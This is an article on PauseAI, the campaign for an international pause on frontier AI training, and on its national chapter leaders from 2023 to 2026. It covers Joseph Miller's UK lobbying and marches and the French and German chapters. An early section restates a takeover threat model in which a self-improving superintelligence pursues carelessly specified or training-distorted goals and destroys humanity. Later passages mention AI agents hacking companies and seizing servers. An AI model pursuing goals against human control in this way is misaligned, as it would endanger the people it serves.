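# The leaders of PauseAI's national chapters

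## From one Dutch founder to a network of national chapters, 2023 to 2025

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to halt the training of more powerful general-purpose AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and by 2026 it had groups in more than fifteen countries. A Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, coordinates these groups under the name PauseAI Global. The national chapters do much of the campaigning, and their leaders organise protests, collect signatures and lobby their own governments. Volunteers run most chapters. The American organisation, PauseAI US, is a separate legal entity that Holly Elmore founded and leads.

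### The demand and the fear behind it

PauseAI asks supporters to sign a statement calling for an international treaty. The treaty would pause the training of "the most powerful general AI systems", often called frontier AI, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Systems already in use would stay legal. PauseAI also wants an international AI safety agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A developer could train a new general system only if its safety were guaranteed, and release it only if it had no dangerous capabilities.

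In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had already asked AI companies in an open letter to pause the training of anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. PauseAI set no time limit. Its statement at first called the pause "temporary", but PauseAI dropped the word in September 2025 because some readers took it as a prediction that the pause would be short.

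In a 2023 article, Meindertsma and Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about threats to human survival, proposed that governments enforce a pause by prohibiting the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4. Regulators would judge this by the amount of computation a training run needs, and would adjust the limit as algorithms became more efficient. Only large companies and data centres could carry out such runs, so inspectors would have few places to watch. The United States and Britain, home to the leading companies, could act first, and a treaty including China would follow. Developers surpassed GPT-4 long ago, and the current statement doesn't mention a specific model.

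Barten and Meindertsma's case for expecting extinction starts with AI that improves itself. An AI system that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks also matches them at AI research, so it can improve AI, and the improved system can do the same again. They know of no established limit to this loop and think it could end in a superintelligence, a system that outsmarts people as easily as people outsmart insects. Such a system would pursue whatever goal it had, even one that its makers had specified carelessly or that training had distorted. It could wipe out humanity without intending to, as people wipe out animal species through farming and building. The companies' answer is alignment, the attempt to make a powerful system act on human values. Barten and Meindertsma regard this as a bet on an unsolved problem, since people disagree about which values to use and engineers could not make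 even the models of 2023 reliably do what anyone wanted.

They compare the contest to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, in which anyone can predict the loser but not the moves. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the article also appeared, objected that an amateur can beat the best chess program if the program starts without its queen. The commenter added that Carlsen's reputation rests on a long record of games, whereas there is no record of wars between people and machines. These objections weaken the certainty of the forecast more than the case for a pause, which requires only a serious chance of catastrophe.

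The proposal is weaker on how the pause would end. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it safely?* (2024), a podcast interview, Meindertsma asked for a pause until developers can build AI that is "provably safe", meaning mathematically guaranteed not to do certain very harmful things. The host, Spencer Greenberg, pointed out that a system able to find flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers, so it is hard to see what the proof would consist of. Meindertsma conceded the point, saying he was not convinced that anyone could build a provably safe system and did not know exactly how to define one. He argued instead that a pause, unlike superhuman AI, can be reversed, so experts could write the standard later and democratic governments could decide when to resume. That is a reasonable argument for pausing first, but if the standard proves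 impossible to meet, the pause becomes permanent, which PauseAI says it does not want.

### A founder and a handful of protesters

Meindertsma had co-founded Argu, an open-source platform meant to involve citizens in public decisions, and ran Ontola, a software firm that builds tools to give people more control over their data. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had first made him worry about AI. He put his job on hold in the spring of 2023, after several years of reading about the subject.

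The first protest took place that May outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was due to speak at an event there. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that he had alerted a journalist beforehand to what was probably the world's first protest against AI. He remembered seven protesters; Politico counted five and called them a "rag-tag group" in its headline. Meindertsma found the description fair, saying they were just worried people, not professional protesters.

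In August 2023 PauseAI protested in The Hague, where the Dutch parliament sits. Three months later its members stood outside Bletchley Park in England, where governments were holding the first international summit on AI safety. The summit's declaration acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Meindertsma thought it was a small first step and wanted binding treaties, citing the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the ban on blinding laser weapons as proof that states can agree to them.

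The foundation followed on 13 February 2024. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, it has Dutch charitable status and an unpaid board of three, with Meindertsma as chairman, Michiel van den Ingh as treasurer and Barten as secretary.

Although PauseAI's foundation is Dutch, its Dutch chapter has lagged behind those of several countries that started later. The chapter's most distinctive campaign came only in December 2025 and concerned ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines able to print the most advanced AI chips. PauseAI demanded that the Dutch government and ASML allow sales only to customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept checks by an independent regulator and impose the same terms on their own business customers. By PauseAI's own count, about 25 people attended the campaign event. ASML was a well-chosen target because no other company can replace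 it and it already withholds its machines from some countries on security grounds.

Volunteers then began building a Dutch chapter almost from scratch. At PauseAI's *2026 Kickstart*, a January meeting in Amsterdam with eleven people registered, Meindertsma gave a talk and the group aimed to agree on "a working structure for the Dutch chapter". Months later, PauseAI NL advertised a "foundational event" where the organisational structure was again on the agenda. An organiser named Joana hosted both events. Marnix van der Schoot has also spoken for PauseAI, at EA Amsterdam's *Should we pause AI?*, a 2026 talk that drew eighteen people. PauseAI's March 2026 list of national leaders has no Dutch entry, so Joana, as organiser, is the closest the chapter has to a current leader. Meindertsma chairs the international board.

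### How volunteers became chapters

Elsewhere the movement grew from a server on Discord, a chat platform. PauseAI recruited members online and held weekly group calls. People who joined from a country without a group started one, usually alone, by handing out flyers or writing to politicians. Most had never organised anything before. If a few others joined in, the new group set up its own Discord server and weekly call. Many groups depended on one or two volunteers, and some collapsed when those people moved away or became busy.

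The first London protests show how loose the arrangement was. In May 2023 organisers there called a lunchtime protest outside Google DeepMind's offices, followed by a weekend of protest outside a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They hoped for up to thirty people, who would stay on the public pavement, talk politely to employees, hand out flyers and perhaps wear costumes. The organisers used PauseAI's name and hashtag, but PauseAI now labels the first London protest "not officially PauseAI" in its list of press coverage. Another small protest followed in July. Joseph Miller, who leads the British chapter, recalls in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that as late as about 2025 its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people and he was running the chapter largely by himself.

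The organisers responded to small crowds by holding protests in many places at once. PauseAI called international protests in October 2023 and in May and November 2024. The best known took place on 13 May 2024, shortly before governments met in Seoul for the second AI safety summit. PauseAI counts protests in thirteen countries that day, including Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. DailyAI's *PauseAI demonstranten eisen een stop op het trainen van AI-modellen* (2024), a news report from the next day, puts protesters in fourteen cities. By these counts, almost every country had a protest in only one city. Weeks earlier, Meindertsma had estimated that PauseAI's largest protest so far had drawn about twenty people. Coordinating protests in thirteen countries was an achievement, but the number of countries is little guide to the number of supporters. PauseAI added Kenya and the Democratic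 Republic of the Congo for the Paris summit in February 2025.

By 2024 Meindertsma had also noticed that the press was losing interest. Journalists had covered the first protests because nobody else was holding any, but later ones got almost no coverage. He told Clearer Thinking that PauseAI was putting more effort into recruitment and that protests were only a small part of its work.

Many of the later chapter leaders were volunteers who joined in those years. An early PauseAI organisation chart lists Elmore as in charge of protests, Miller of data science, and Maxime Fournes, a French machine learning engineer, of welcoming new members. Meindertsma handled fundraising and small grants. The Discord server had over 1,500 people on it. In September 2025, PauseAI reported over 600 members, chapters in 13 countries and just over 700 signatures on its statement. All these figures come from PauseAI,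 and they measure different things. The signature count is the most discouraging, since signing takes a minute and the campaign was more than two years old.

### The change of leadership in December 2025

In the same September newsletter, PauseAI announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute that allowed it to advertise four paid posts, two of them for the leaders of the British and French chapters. Until then it had relied mostly on volunteers, though at one stage it had funding for two contractors.

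In December Fournes became chief executive. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* (2025) recounts that he left a career in machine learning after the advances of 2022, joined PauseAI in November 2023 and built up its French chapter. Clémence Peyrot, previously a campaign manager at the animal advocacy group PAZ, took over in France. Meindertsma stayed on as chairman of the board.

PauseAI also changed how it makes decisions. Previously, a leadership group of about twenty people had shaped its direction, with different members attending each meeting. A paid executive team of three now decides: Fournes, the organising director Irina Tavera and the communications director Jonathan Moody. The board approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes, but stays out of daily business. Senior volunteers can join a monthly advisory council by invitation. Under the council's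 principle of "disagree and commit", members may argue against a proposal but accept the executive's decision once it is made.

The handover took some months. In February 2026 PauseAI still listed Miller in its six-person leadership team. By 22 March, a newer version of its *About Us* listed only the three executives at the top, with Miller among the national leaders.

This brought chapter leaders faster decisions but less say in them. The executive picks the themes of international campaigns after consulting the chapters, which then adapt them to local conditions. Leaders also differ in whom they answer to. PauseAI Global pays the directors of chapters it considers strategically important, while other leaders are volunteers or work for their own chapter.

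### The rules for a chapter leader

In February 2026, PauseAI still used an informal checklist for starting a national chapter. The suggested steps were to open a project on Discord, contact the central team, design a logo and a flyer, and find a good venue for a launch event. Formal requirements replaced the checklist within weeks.

PauseAI Global (2026) adopted a federation charter on 26 March that sorts groups into tiers by maturity and accountability. A local group is an informal gathering in a city or country. It needs approval from the national chapter's leader or the organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on the website. A chapter must have shown that it can sustain campaigns, keep a core team together and uphold the organisation's standards. In return, it gets more support and carries more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

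Every chapter also adopts the shared core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct, which it may add to but not contradict. Chapters refer important press requests to the communications director. PauseAI Global can enforce these rules by revoking a chapter's brand licence. It also wants full control of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use, though it says it had not yet achieved this in mid-2026.

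The working rules are more demanding than the charter. PauseAI requires a chapter to sign a memorandum of understanding and to appoint a national lead and a communications lead. The national lead meets the organising director every month to go over goals and progress. Recruitment targets rise with size:

| Active members | New sign-ups per month |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 | at least 5 |
| 20 to 50 | at least 10 |
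| Over 50 | at least 20 |

Each month a chapter should also collect 20 signatures, hold a social event and carry out one campaign action, such as a petition or a meeting with an official's staff. It should post on social media three or four times a week and hold a public protest every quarter. PauseAI describes these as targets and accepts that not every chapter will meet them all. If a chapter falls short for three months without explanation, the organising director gets in touch, and the chapter may go back to being an informal community.

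These targets are ambitious for people who also have jobs. If all thirteen listed countries outside the United States met the signature target, they would collect 780 signatures in three months, more than the statement had gathered in total by September 2025. The rules also give PauseAI Global limited power over its strongest chapters. It encourages chapters to raise their own money, and a chapter that does so has little to lose except the name and the shared accounts.

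### The national leaders

PauseAI listed the following national leaders as of 22 March 2026.

| Country | Leader |
|---|---|
| Australia | Michael Huang and Peter Horniak |
| Canada | Jeremy Eliosoff |
| Czechia | Matěj Jaroš |
| France | Clémence Peyrot |
| Germany | Benjamin Schmidt |
| Italy | Giulia Consonni |
| Kenya | Seth Momanyi Ouko |
| Nigeria | Khadija Sabiu |
| Romania | Raluca Spataru |
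| Serbia | Svetozar Jankovic |
| Spain | Ayoze García González |
| Sweden | Carl (first name only) |
| United Kingdom | Joseph Miller |
| United States | Holly Elmore (PauseAI US) |

Such lists go out of date quickly. A month earlier, Nicolas Lacombe had led the Canadian chapter and Italy had no entry. Belgium is missing, although volunteers founded a chapter there within weeks of a PauseAI training conference in Brussels in February 2026. Schmidt was still campaigning in September, when the Walsroder Zeitung profiled him in *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026). The American entry has changed most, because PauseAI Global has publicly withdrawn its endorsement of Elmore's organisation. Readers of the forum LessWrong debated that decision under the post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* (2026).

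## Joseph Miller and PauseAI UK, 2025 to 2026

Joseph Miller went to PauseAI's first London protest in 2023 and began spending most of his time on the British chapter around spring 2025. He told Tom Foot, a local reporter, that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, came to that first protest (*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, 2026). Matilda da Rui has since joined as deputy director, and PauseAI's sign-up page for a February 2026 march lists her and Miller as the hosts.

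The chapter has few people it can count on. In 2026, Miller estimated in replies under a fundraising post that about 20 volunteers worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and that about 100 would fairly reliably turn up when asked. He thinks his members' inexperience in campaigning is an advantage, because it interests journalists and makes the group less off-putting to people who avoid politics. He keeps the chapter non-partisan and its tone measured. It campaigns more on the risks of human-level and superhuman AI than on the harms of current products.

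In June 2025 the chapter ran the first PauseCon on behalf of PauseAI Global. PauseCon is a conference that trains volunteers in organising and lobbying. Miller counted about 60 volunteers from around the world. The speakers included Connor Leahy and Rob Miles, both well known for warning about AI. Miller has found that people sign up for a conference more readily than for a protest, so he likes to hold the two close together and invite the same people to both. That month's protest was against Google DeepMind, the London-based AI company that Google bought in 2014.

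### The campaign against Google DeepMind

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Google and other developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether and how outsiders, such as government safety institutes, had taken part in testing.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out two weeks later that Google had made a similar promise at the White House in 2023. A Google product director said the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model was ready for full production. But days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. According to TIME, Google took 22 days to publish a short model card, the document in which a developer describes a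 model and its tests. On 28 April it added 17 pages of results, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

PauseAI gathered outside DeepMind's offices on 30 June and staged a mock trial of the company. The organisers call it their biggest protest up to then in PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*. MIT Technology Review, in an article that Infotechzy (2026) reposted, put the crowd at a few dozen. The protesters asked Google for three things:

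- to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- to set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models
- to name the agencies and outside testers involved in each release, with the dates of their work

These were small requests for a group that wants to stop all frontier training. PauseAI asked Google only to honour promises the company had already made. Politicians could support that without supporting a pause, which probably helped with the next step.

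That step was an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, with the same three demands. Chapter members emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. When the chapter published the letter on 29 August, 60 members of the Commons and Lords had signed, and Miller later gave the total as 63. The signatories came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks drivers for feedback when the brakes fail.

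Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In her Fortune article on the letter, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), Beatrice Nolan noted that Meta had published an equally thin model card for Llama 4 and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. Miller told TIME that he had singled out Google because it was nearby.

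PauseAI had given TIME the letter before publication, and Google told the magazine, for the first time, that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it to the public. This supports the criticism but does not by itself prove a broken promise, because by PauseAI's own summary the companies had agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves them discretion over when testers get access. The charge about disclosure is stronger. Google had promised to explain whether governments took part in testing, and it did so for this model five months after release, in reply to a journalist.

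A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before release. Miller calls this notable in his account of the chapter's year, leaving readers to infer that the letter helped, but his only evidence is the order of events. Early access was not among the letter's three demands, and Miller does not say whether Google gave the institute early access to models before Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it had, Gemini 3 Pro was a return to normal practice. The letter may still have played a part, since it drew attention to the lack of early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but journalists had been questioning Google about its testing since the spring. PauseAI UK has a better claim to credit for the admission about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out through an article about the letter.

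### Lobbying Parliament

Miller took the affair as proof that voluntary commitments do not work and that Britain needs "real regulation". Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests. The government then delayed its plans for a law.

In October 2025 the chapter showed a documentary in Parliament about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor had vetoed the year before. Miller wrote in the fundraising post that the screening had helped inform MPs and peers about what a British bill could contain. The film's director, Michaël Trazzi, asked in the comments how many had come. Miller answered that two MPs, one peer and four or five parliamentary staff had attended.

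In December, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second chamber of the House of Commons where members discuss issues without passing laws. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate and helped organise it, sent a memo to every MP, and drafted parts of some speeches. Several signatories of the DeepMind letter spoke, so the letter had given the chapter contacts it could use again. When Trazzi pressed him for names, Miller said he believed that Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam had used the chapter's notes. None of the three belonged to the governing Labour Party.

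The chapter's contact with Mohamed went furthest. He asked the chapter for ideas when he had the chance to put oral questions to ministers, and he tabled one of its proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment that Miller has described in public would create a channel for telling the AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. Lake stayed in touch but did not table the chapter's text. The chapter also sent written evidence to the committee examining the bill. When Miller last described the effort, shortly before the summer of 2026, he was still asking other MPs to co-sign and mentioned no support from ministers. It is unclear what happened to the amendment after that. Any MP can table an amendment, but few become law without the government's backing.

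Miller accepts that even a successful amendment would have fallen far short of a pause. He supports lesser measures partly because they make AI somewhat safer and partly because working on them gives the chapter credibility with politicians. He has also started a campaign for a bill that would make AI developers liable for harm their systems cause. He considers it the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon.

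By September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said a ban was not the right approach. About as many politicians had signed the DeepMind letter a year earlier, but that letter asked only for better documentation. The timing alone does not show that PauseAI UK caused this shift to stronger demands.

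### From King's Cross to Downing Street

On 28 February 2026 the chapter marched with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harms AI already causes. They walked from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. The marchers called on the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, as Hassabis had already done in principle. Afterwards they held a discussion modelled on a citizens' assembly, an idea promoted by Assemble, another organiser.

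People who worry about future superhuman AI have often been at odds with people who worry about AI's present harms, so a joint march was unusual. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global told the crowd outside DeepMind that the groups disagreed on many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down. That demand is looser than PauseAI's own, but Miller considered the coalition a great success.

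PauseAI put the turnout at more than 300 and called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI. Pull the Plug, the other organiser, estimated 500. A volunteer writing for Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) recalled "thousands". Miller said the count was uncertain because he tries to count the most people present at any one moment, and this crowd was too large to see all at once. He also said PauseAI and Pull the Plug had come in equal numbers. That would give PauseAI about 150 marchers, though he thought this slightly too low because many people supported both groups.

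In September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking companies, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger said he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Days later PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street, on 15 September according to Foot and on 16 September according to IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026). Miller told Foot that 10% was "somewhat optimistic" if development continued, but that he did not expect extinction because he thought people would see the danger and stop. He argued that the public would have to give up less for a pause than for climate policy, since nobody would have to stop using energy. This is true of ordinary people's daily lives, but it leaves out the companies and governments that would have to give up the race, and they are the ones PauseAI has to persuade.

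Foot also reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. On 21 November the chapter led a march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to demand a pause. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, put the crowd at nearly a thousand, most of them young. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, also gave a figure of around 1,000 and added that PauseAI described the rally as its largest. *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026), on the Turkish news site Haberler, reported only "hundreds". None of the three cites a police count, so a thousand is best read as an upper estimate. If Foot's figure is right, at most one in twenty of the new sign-ups marched, taking "tens of thousands" to mean at least 20,000.

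Other groups now hold this kind of protest too. On 5 December, Pull the Plug and the environmental protest group Extinction Rebellion walked the same route under the name March Against the Machines, which the February march had also used. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) reported hundreds of demonstrators. Their demands included limits on the growth of data centres.

### Two routes to a pause, and an objection

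Miller thinks the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve. As AI improves, more people reach the point where they worry. On this view, people become worried mainly because they see AI improving, and the chapter's job is to organise those who are already worried. The rush of sign-ups in September fits this idea well.

He has sketched two ways an organised public could bring about a pause. In one, PauseAI UK becomes a lobby with 10,000 dedicated volunteers, including 20 in every MP's constituency. They would write to the MP, ask for meetings and attend them together. His model is the American sugar lobby, which once kept a congressman's phone ringing for five weeks. Twenty volunteers in each of Britain's 650 constituencies would make 13,000, rather than 10,000.

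Trazzi asked how realistic 10,000 was. Miller put the chance of reaching it before AI transforms the world at about 20% with the chapter's current staff and money, and at about 50% with ten staff. He also relaxed the standard for who counts to anyone who gives five hours a month, including time at protests. Even if the 100 or so people who reliably turn up all met that standard, the chapter would have to grow a hundredfold.

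Miller's other route is a mass movement. In this scenario, protests keep doubling in size until a serious but survivable AI disaster frightens millions of people. PauseAI UK then calls a march on Westminster, a million people come, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a global pause.

Trazzi doubted this. If protests doubled every seven months, he calculated, about 10,000 people would be marching by February 2029, when one forecasting group expects AI to outperform the best human experts. A million would be a hundred times more, so the plan depends on the disaster. He gave rough odds of 0.5 that the doubling continues, 0.1 that a suitable disaster happens and 0.1 that the government responds as hoped:

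0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Trazzi would discount this further because large protests might happen without PauseAI and Britain might not be able to bring about a treaty. He stressed that he valued the chapter's work and hoped it would get funding.

Miller replied that the last two probabilities are not independent. A government that would ignore a march in ordinary times is much more likely to act after a disaster, so the final number should be the chance of a response *given* the disaster, which he called fairly high. He also thought 0.1 was too confident for the disaster and suggested 0.3. He gave no number for "fairly high", but if it means 0.5, the product becomes 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%, fifteen times Trazzi's figure. Miller is right about the method, but the larger estimate still depends on a guess about how a frightened government would behave, and governments can respond to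 a disaster in many ways short of negotiating a pause.

The doubling is easier to check. Miller had described it as a very rough trend and told Trazzi that nobody should take seven months as a precise figure. The November march came about 8.75 months after the February one, which is 1.25 doublings at that rate. That predicts about 710 people in November if the starting figure is the 300 who marched in February, or about 360 if it is the 150 who came for PauseAI. A turnout of 1,000 exceeds both predictions, while "hundreds" is compatible with either. The September headlines also appeared between the two marches, and Miller told Foot that everything had changed suddenly, which fits a jump better than steady growth.

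An earlier protest, in February 2025, also complicates the theory. Turnout fell, and Miller explained that he had been busy and had put far less work into organising it. He said attendance always depends heavily on the organising effort. Progress in AI may make more people worried, but they don't come to a protest unless someone works to get them there, and in Britain that has mostly been Miller.

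### Paying for the chapter

PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, by Miller's figures. PauseAI Global paid for all of it until 2026, when it began asking its chapters to become separate legal entities and raise their own money. It could fund the British chapter only until the end of June, and Miller wrote in his fundraising post that the chapter had no money beyond that date. In the final month he reported donations of about £5,000, enough to run the chapter for less than three weeks.

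The chapter survived. Miller was still its director in September, and it held its largest march almost five months after the deadline. It is less clear who has funded it since the deadline.

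## Chapter leaders in France, Germany, Australia and beyond, 2025 to 2026

Miller's hope of placing 20 volunteers in every British constituency rests on a belief, shared by other chapter leaders, that politicians who privately agree with PauseAI will do nothing until organised voters push them. Da Rui and Fournes set out this argument in a June 2026 fundraising post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, with contributions from the German chapter leader, Benjamin Schmidt. The post's figures for the chapters' work are PauseAI's own.

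### Why private agreement is not enough

Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and mostly believes it. To act on it, she would have to oppose an industry that her own government is courting for investment, while her colleagues waited to see who ended up looking foolish. Her voters never write to her about AI, so she goes back to the subjects they do write about. Six months of letters from voters might change that, but a better briefing would not.

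They say they saw this happen at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, where, by their account, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. In their summary of the post, they make the stronger claim that an unnamed MEP "could not act" without that support. The difference matters because a politician who asks for public support may intend to use it or may be politely declining, and one remark isn't enough to tell which.

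Fournes used to work in quantitative finance, and he compares politicians to fund managers, who lose clients when they alone lose money but not when everyone does. When politicians speak up early about AI, they risk being wrong alone. A visible movement reduces that risk because others have publicly taken the same position.

Letters from voters would not produce a treaty by themselves. Da Rui and Fournes expect that some event will first have to make governments briefly willing to consider things they had ruled out, and that only a movement built beforehand can use that opportunity. Such an opportunity seemed to arise in September 2026. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes urged people working on AI safety to spend the next few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and politicians, joining protests and speaking out. He wanted Burnham to convene a treaty summit and Donald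 Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that organisation matters more than opinion, in response to sceptics who doubt that public opinion has much influence on a decision like this. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that political leaders take notice of a movement when it displays worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, a legislator judges letters by how many arrive and how much trouble people took to send them, rather than by how well they are written.

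Readers of the post raised a counterexample, a government ban on Anthropic's model Fable that had not needed a mass movement. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say politicians never move without an organised public. He argued instead that a lasting international pause would restrain both a powerful industry and governments that want supremacy in AI, and that sympathetic politicians will not take that on unless something pushes back against those interests. He added that another executive could lift such a ban as quickly as the first imposed it. This second point is the better one, since a pause that ends with the next election is worth little.

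Da Rui and Fournes also mention that countries agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, which counts against their argument. They reply that the incentives to continue are far greater with AI. That is probably true, but it also makes PauseAI's task harder, because outweighing greater incentives takes a larger movement.

### France

Fournes worked for PauseAI full-time and unpaid for two years, mostly on building the French chapter. He calls it the work he is proudest of. In those early years the chapter held what PauseAI describes as the largest French-speaking conference on AI safety so far.

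Clémence Peyrot took over the French chapter when Fournes became chief executive in December 2025. By June 2026 it had more than a hundred paying members, employed its own staff, and had started ten local groups since December. Subscriptions from a hundred or so members would not normally cover a salary, so the chapter probably has other donors. Da Rui and Fournes call it PauseAI's first self-sustaining chapter. PauseAI UK had secured funding only until the end of June.

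Before the 2026 municipal elections, the French chapter asked candidates to sign pledges on AI safety. The campaign got national press coverage, but Da Rui and Fournes do not report how many candidates signed. Mayors have no say in how companies train AI models, but the pledges could still be useful later because delegates of the municipal councils elect most of the French Senate.

The chapter's next campaign was about work. PauseAI Global had chosen the theme "AI is not just coming for your job" for all its chapters, as a way of reaching people who worry about employment and then talking to them about catastrophe. In France the chapter:

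- ran a public survey that Le Monde relayed
- published an opinion piece in Le Nouvel Obs
- held demonstrations in several cities, three of them at the same time
- recruited six partner organisations
- collected over seventy testimonies
- got supporters to send an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers

Da Rui and Fournes present this as an example of what a strong chapter can do. The list of activities is impressive, but they mention no reply from a minister or member of parliament.

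They also see a risk in the theme: the press could portray PauseAI as hostile to technology, and they want it to keep its distance from general anti-AI feeling. Yet someone who joins because their job is threatened may want job protection more than a treaty on superintelligence. PauseAI responds by keeping every chapter to the single demand for a pause. There is some support for this approach from London, where Da Rui and Fournes report that people who came to the assembly after the February march because of AI's present harms settled on a pause of their own accord.

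The French chapter also campaigned around the G7 summit on its own initiative, and turned the campaign into a kit other chapters could reuse. In November it turned to the United States and China, the two governments that matter most for a treaty. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, announced a march on 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one. According to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, the organisers, who included the group Stop The AI Race, wanted Trump and Xi to agree to end the AI race when they met in China a few days later. The route was to finish at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and marches were planned in San Francisco, New York and Washington on the same day. Both notices predate the march, so it is unclear how many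 people came.

### Germany

Benjamin Schmidt, 30, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. He told the Walsroder Zeitung that as a computer science student ten or twelve years ago, he had thought a superior machine was possible but at least 50 years away. He had also assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it. ChatGPT and then AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, convinced him that the danger was close. He was surprised that so few people seemed to care where the technology was heading.

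The newspaper profiled Schmidt in September 2026 after a PauseAI rally in Berlin, one of the first of its kind in Germany. The headline was about why so few people take to the streets over their worries about AI. Schmidt's own past suggests one reason, which is that people can believe in the danger for years and still stay at home if it seems distant and somebody else's job to address.

The chapter calls Schmidt its co-leader, but its November press release, PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), does not name his counterpart. Simon Sperl is in charge of policy. Schmidt also speaks for the chapter in the national media. After safety incidents at AI companies in the summer, he warned in Deutschlandfunk's radio news report *Nach Sicherheitsvorfällen* (2026) that AI could one day take control of entire servers.

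The chapter has had more success with professors and politicians than with crowds. Before the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, it published an appeal asking the German government to support red lines (limits that AI development must not cross) and an international safety agreement. By June, 152 professors had signed it, and by November 153 had, including Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics. A newsletter from the weekly Die Zeit covered the appeal, and national radio mentioned it several times. Like the British letter to DeepMind, the appeal was milder than PauseAI's own demand.

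By June the chapter had also briefed more than 40 of the 630 members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, on the risk of extinction (about 6%). In November it reported contact with more than 100 members' offices since January (about 16%), though "contact" may cover anything from a long meeting to a few emails.

In the autumn some German leaders began to sound more like PauseAI. Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed a declaration at the United Nations on controlling frontier AI models, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, proposed an international supervisory body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as PauseAI had. The chapter did not claim credit for either step, and such a claim would have been hard to justify, since September's alarm about AI reached governments everywhere. PauseAI Deutschland pointed out that nobody in the Bundestag had begun anything comparable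 to the British bill to ban superintelligence.

On 1 November, the day before the government's digital summit, the chapter held a rally at the Brandenburg Gate. It wanted Germany to open talks with other EU countries and Britain on a treaty. Karl-Ludwig von Wendt, who writes novels about runaway AI under the name Karl Olsberg, told the crowd that the real problem was human stupidity, such as racing to be the first to build an AI that nobody can control. The chapter counted about 90 participants, fewer than had signed the professors' appeal. Turnout in London three weeks later was in the hundreds even by the lowest press estimate.

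The chapter's method of starting local groups may matter more than one rally. Da Rui and Fournes describe how it works:

1. A local leader comes forward, either from among the volunteers or through existing communities of effective altruists and people interested in AI safety.
2. A volunteer who manages local groups full-time plans a first event with people in the city, then travels there to help with flyers and online publicity.
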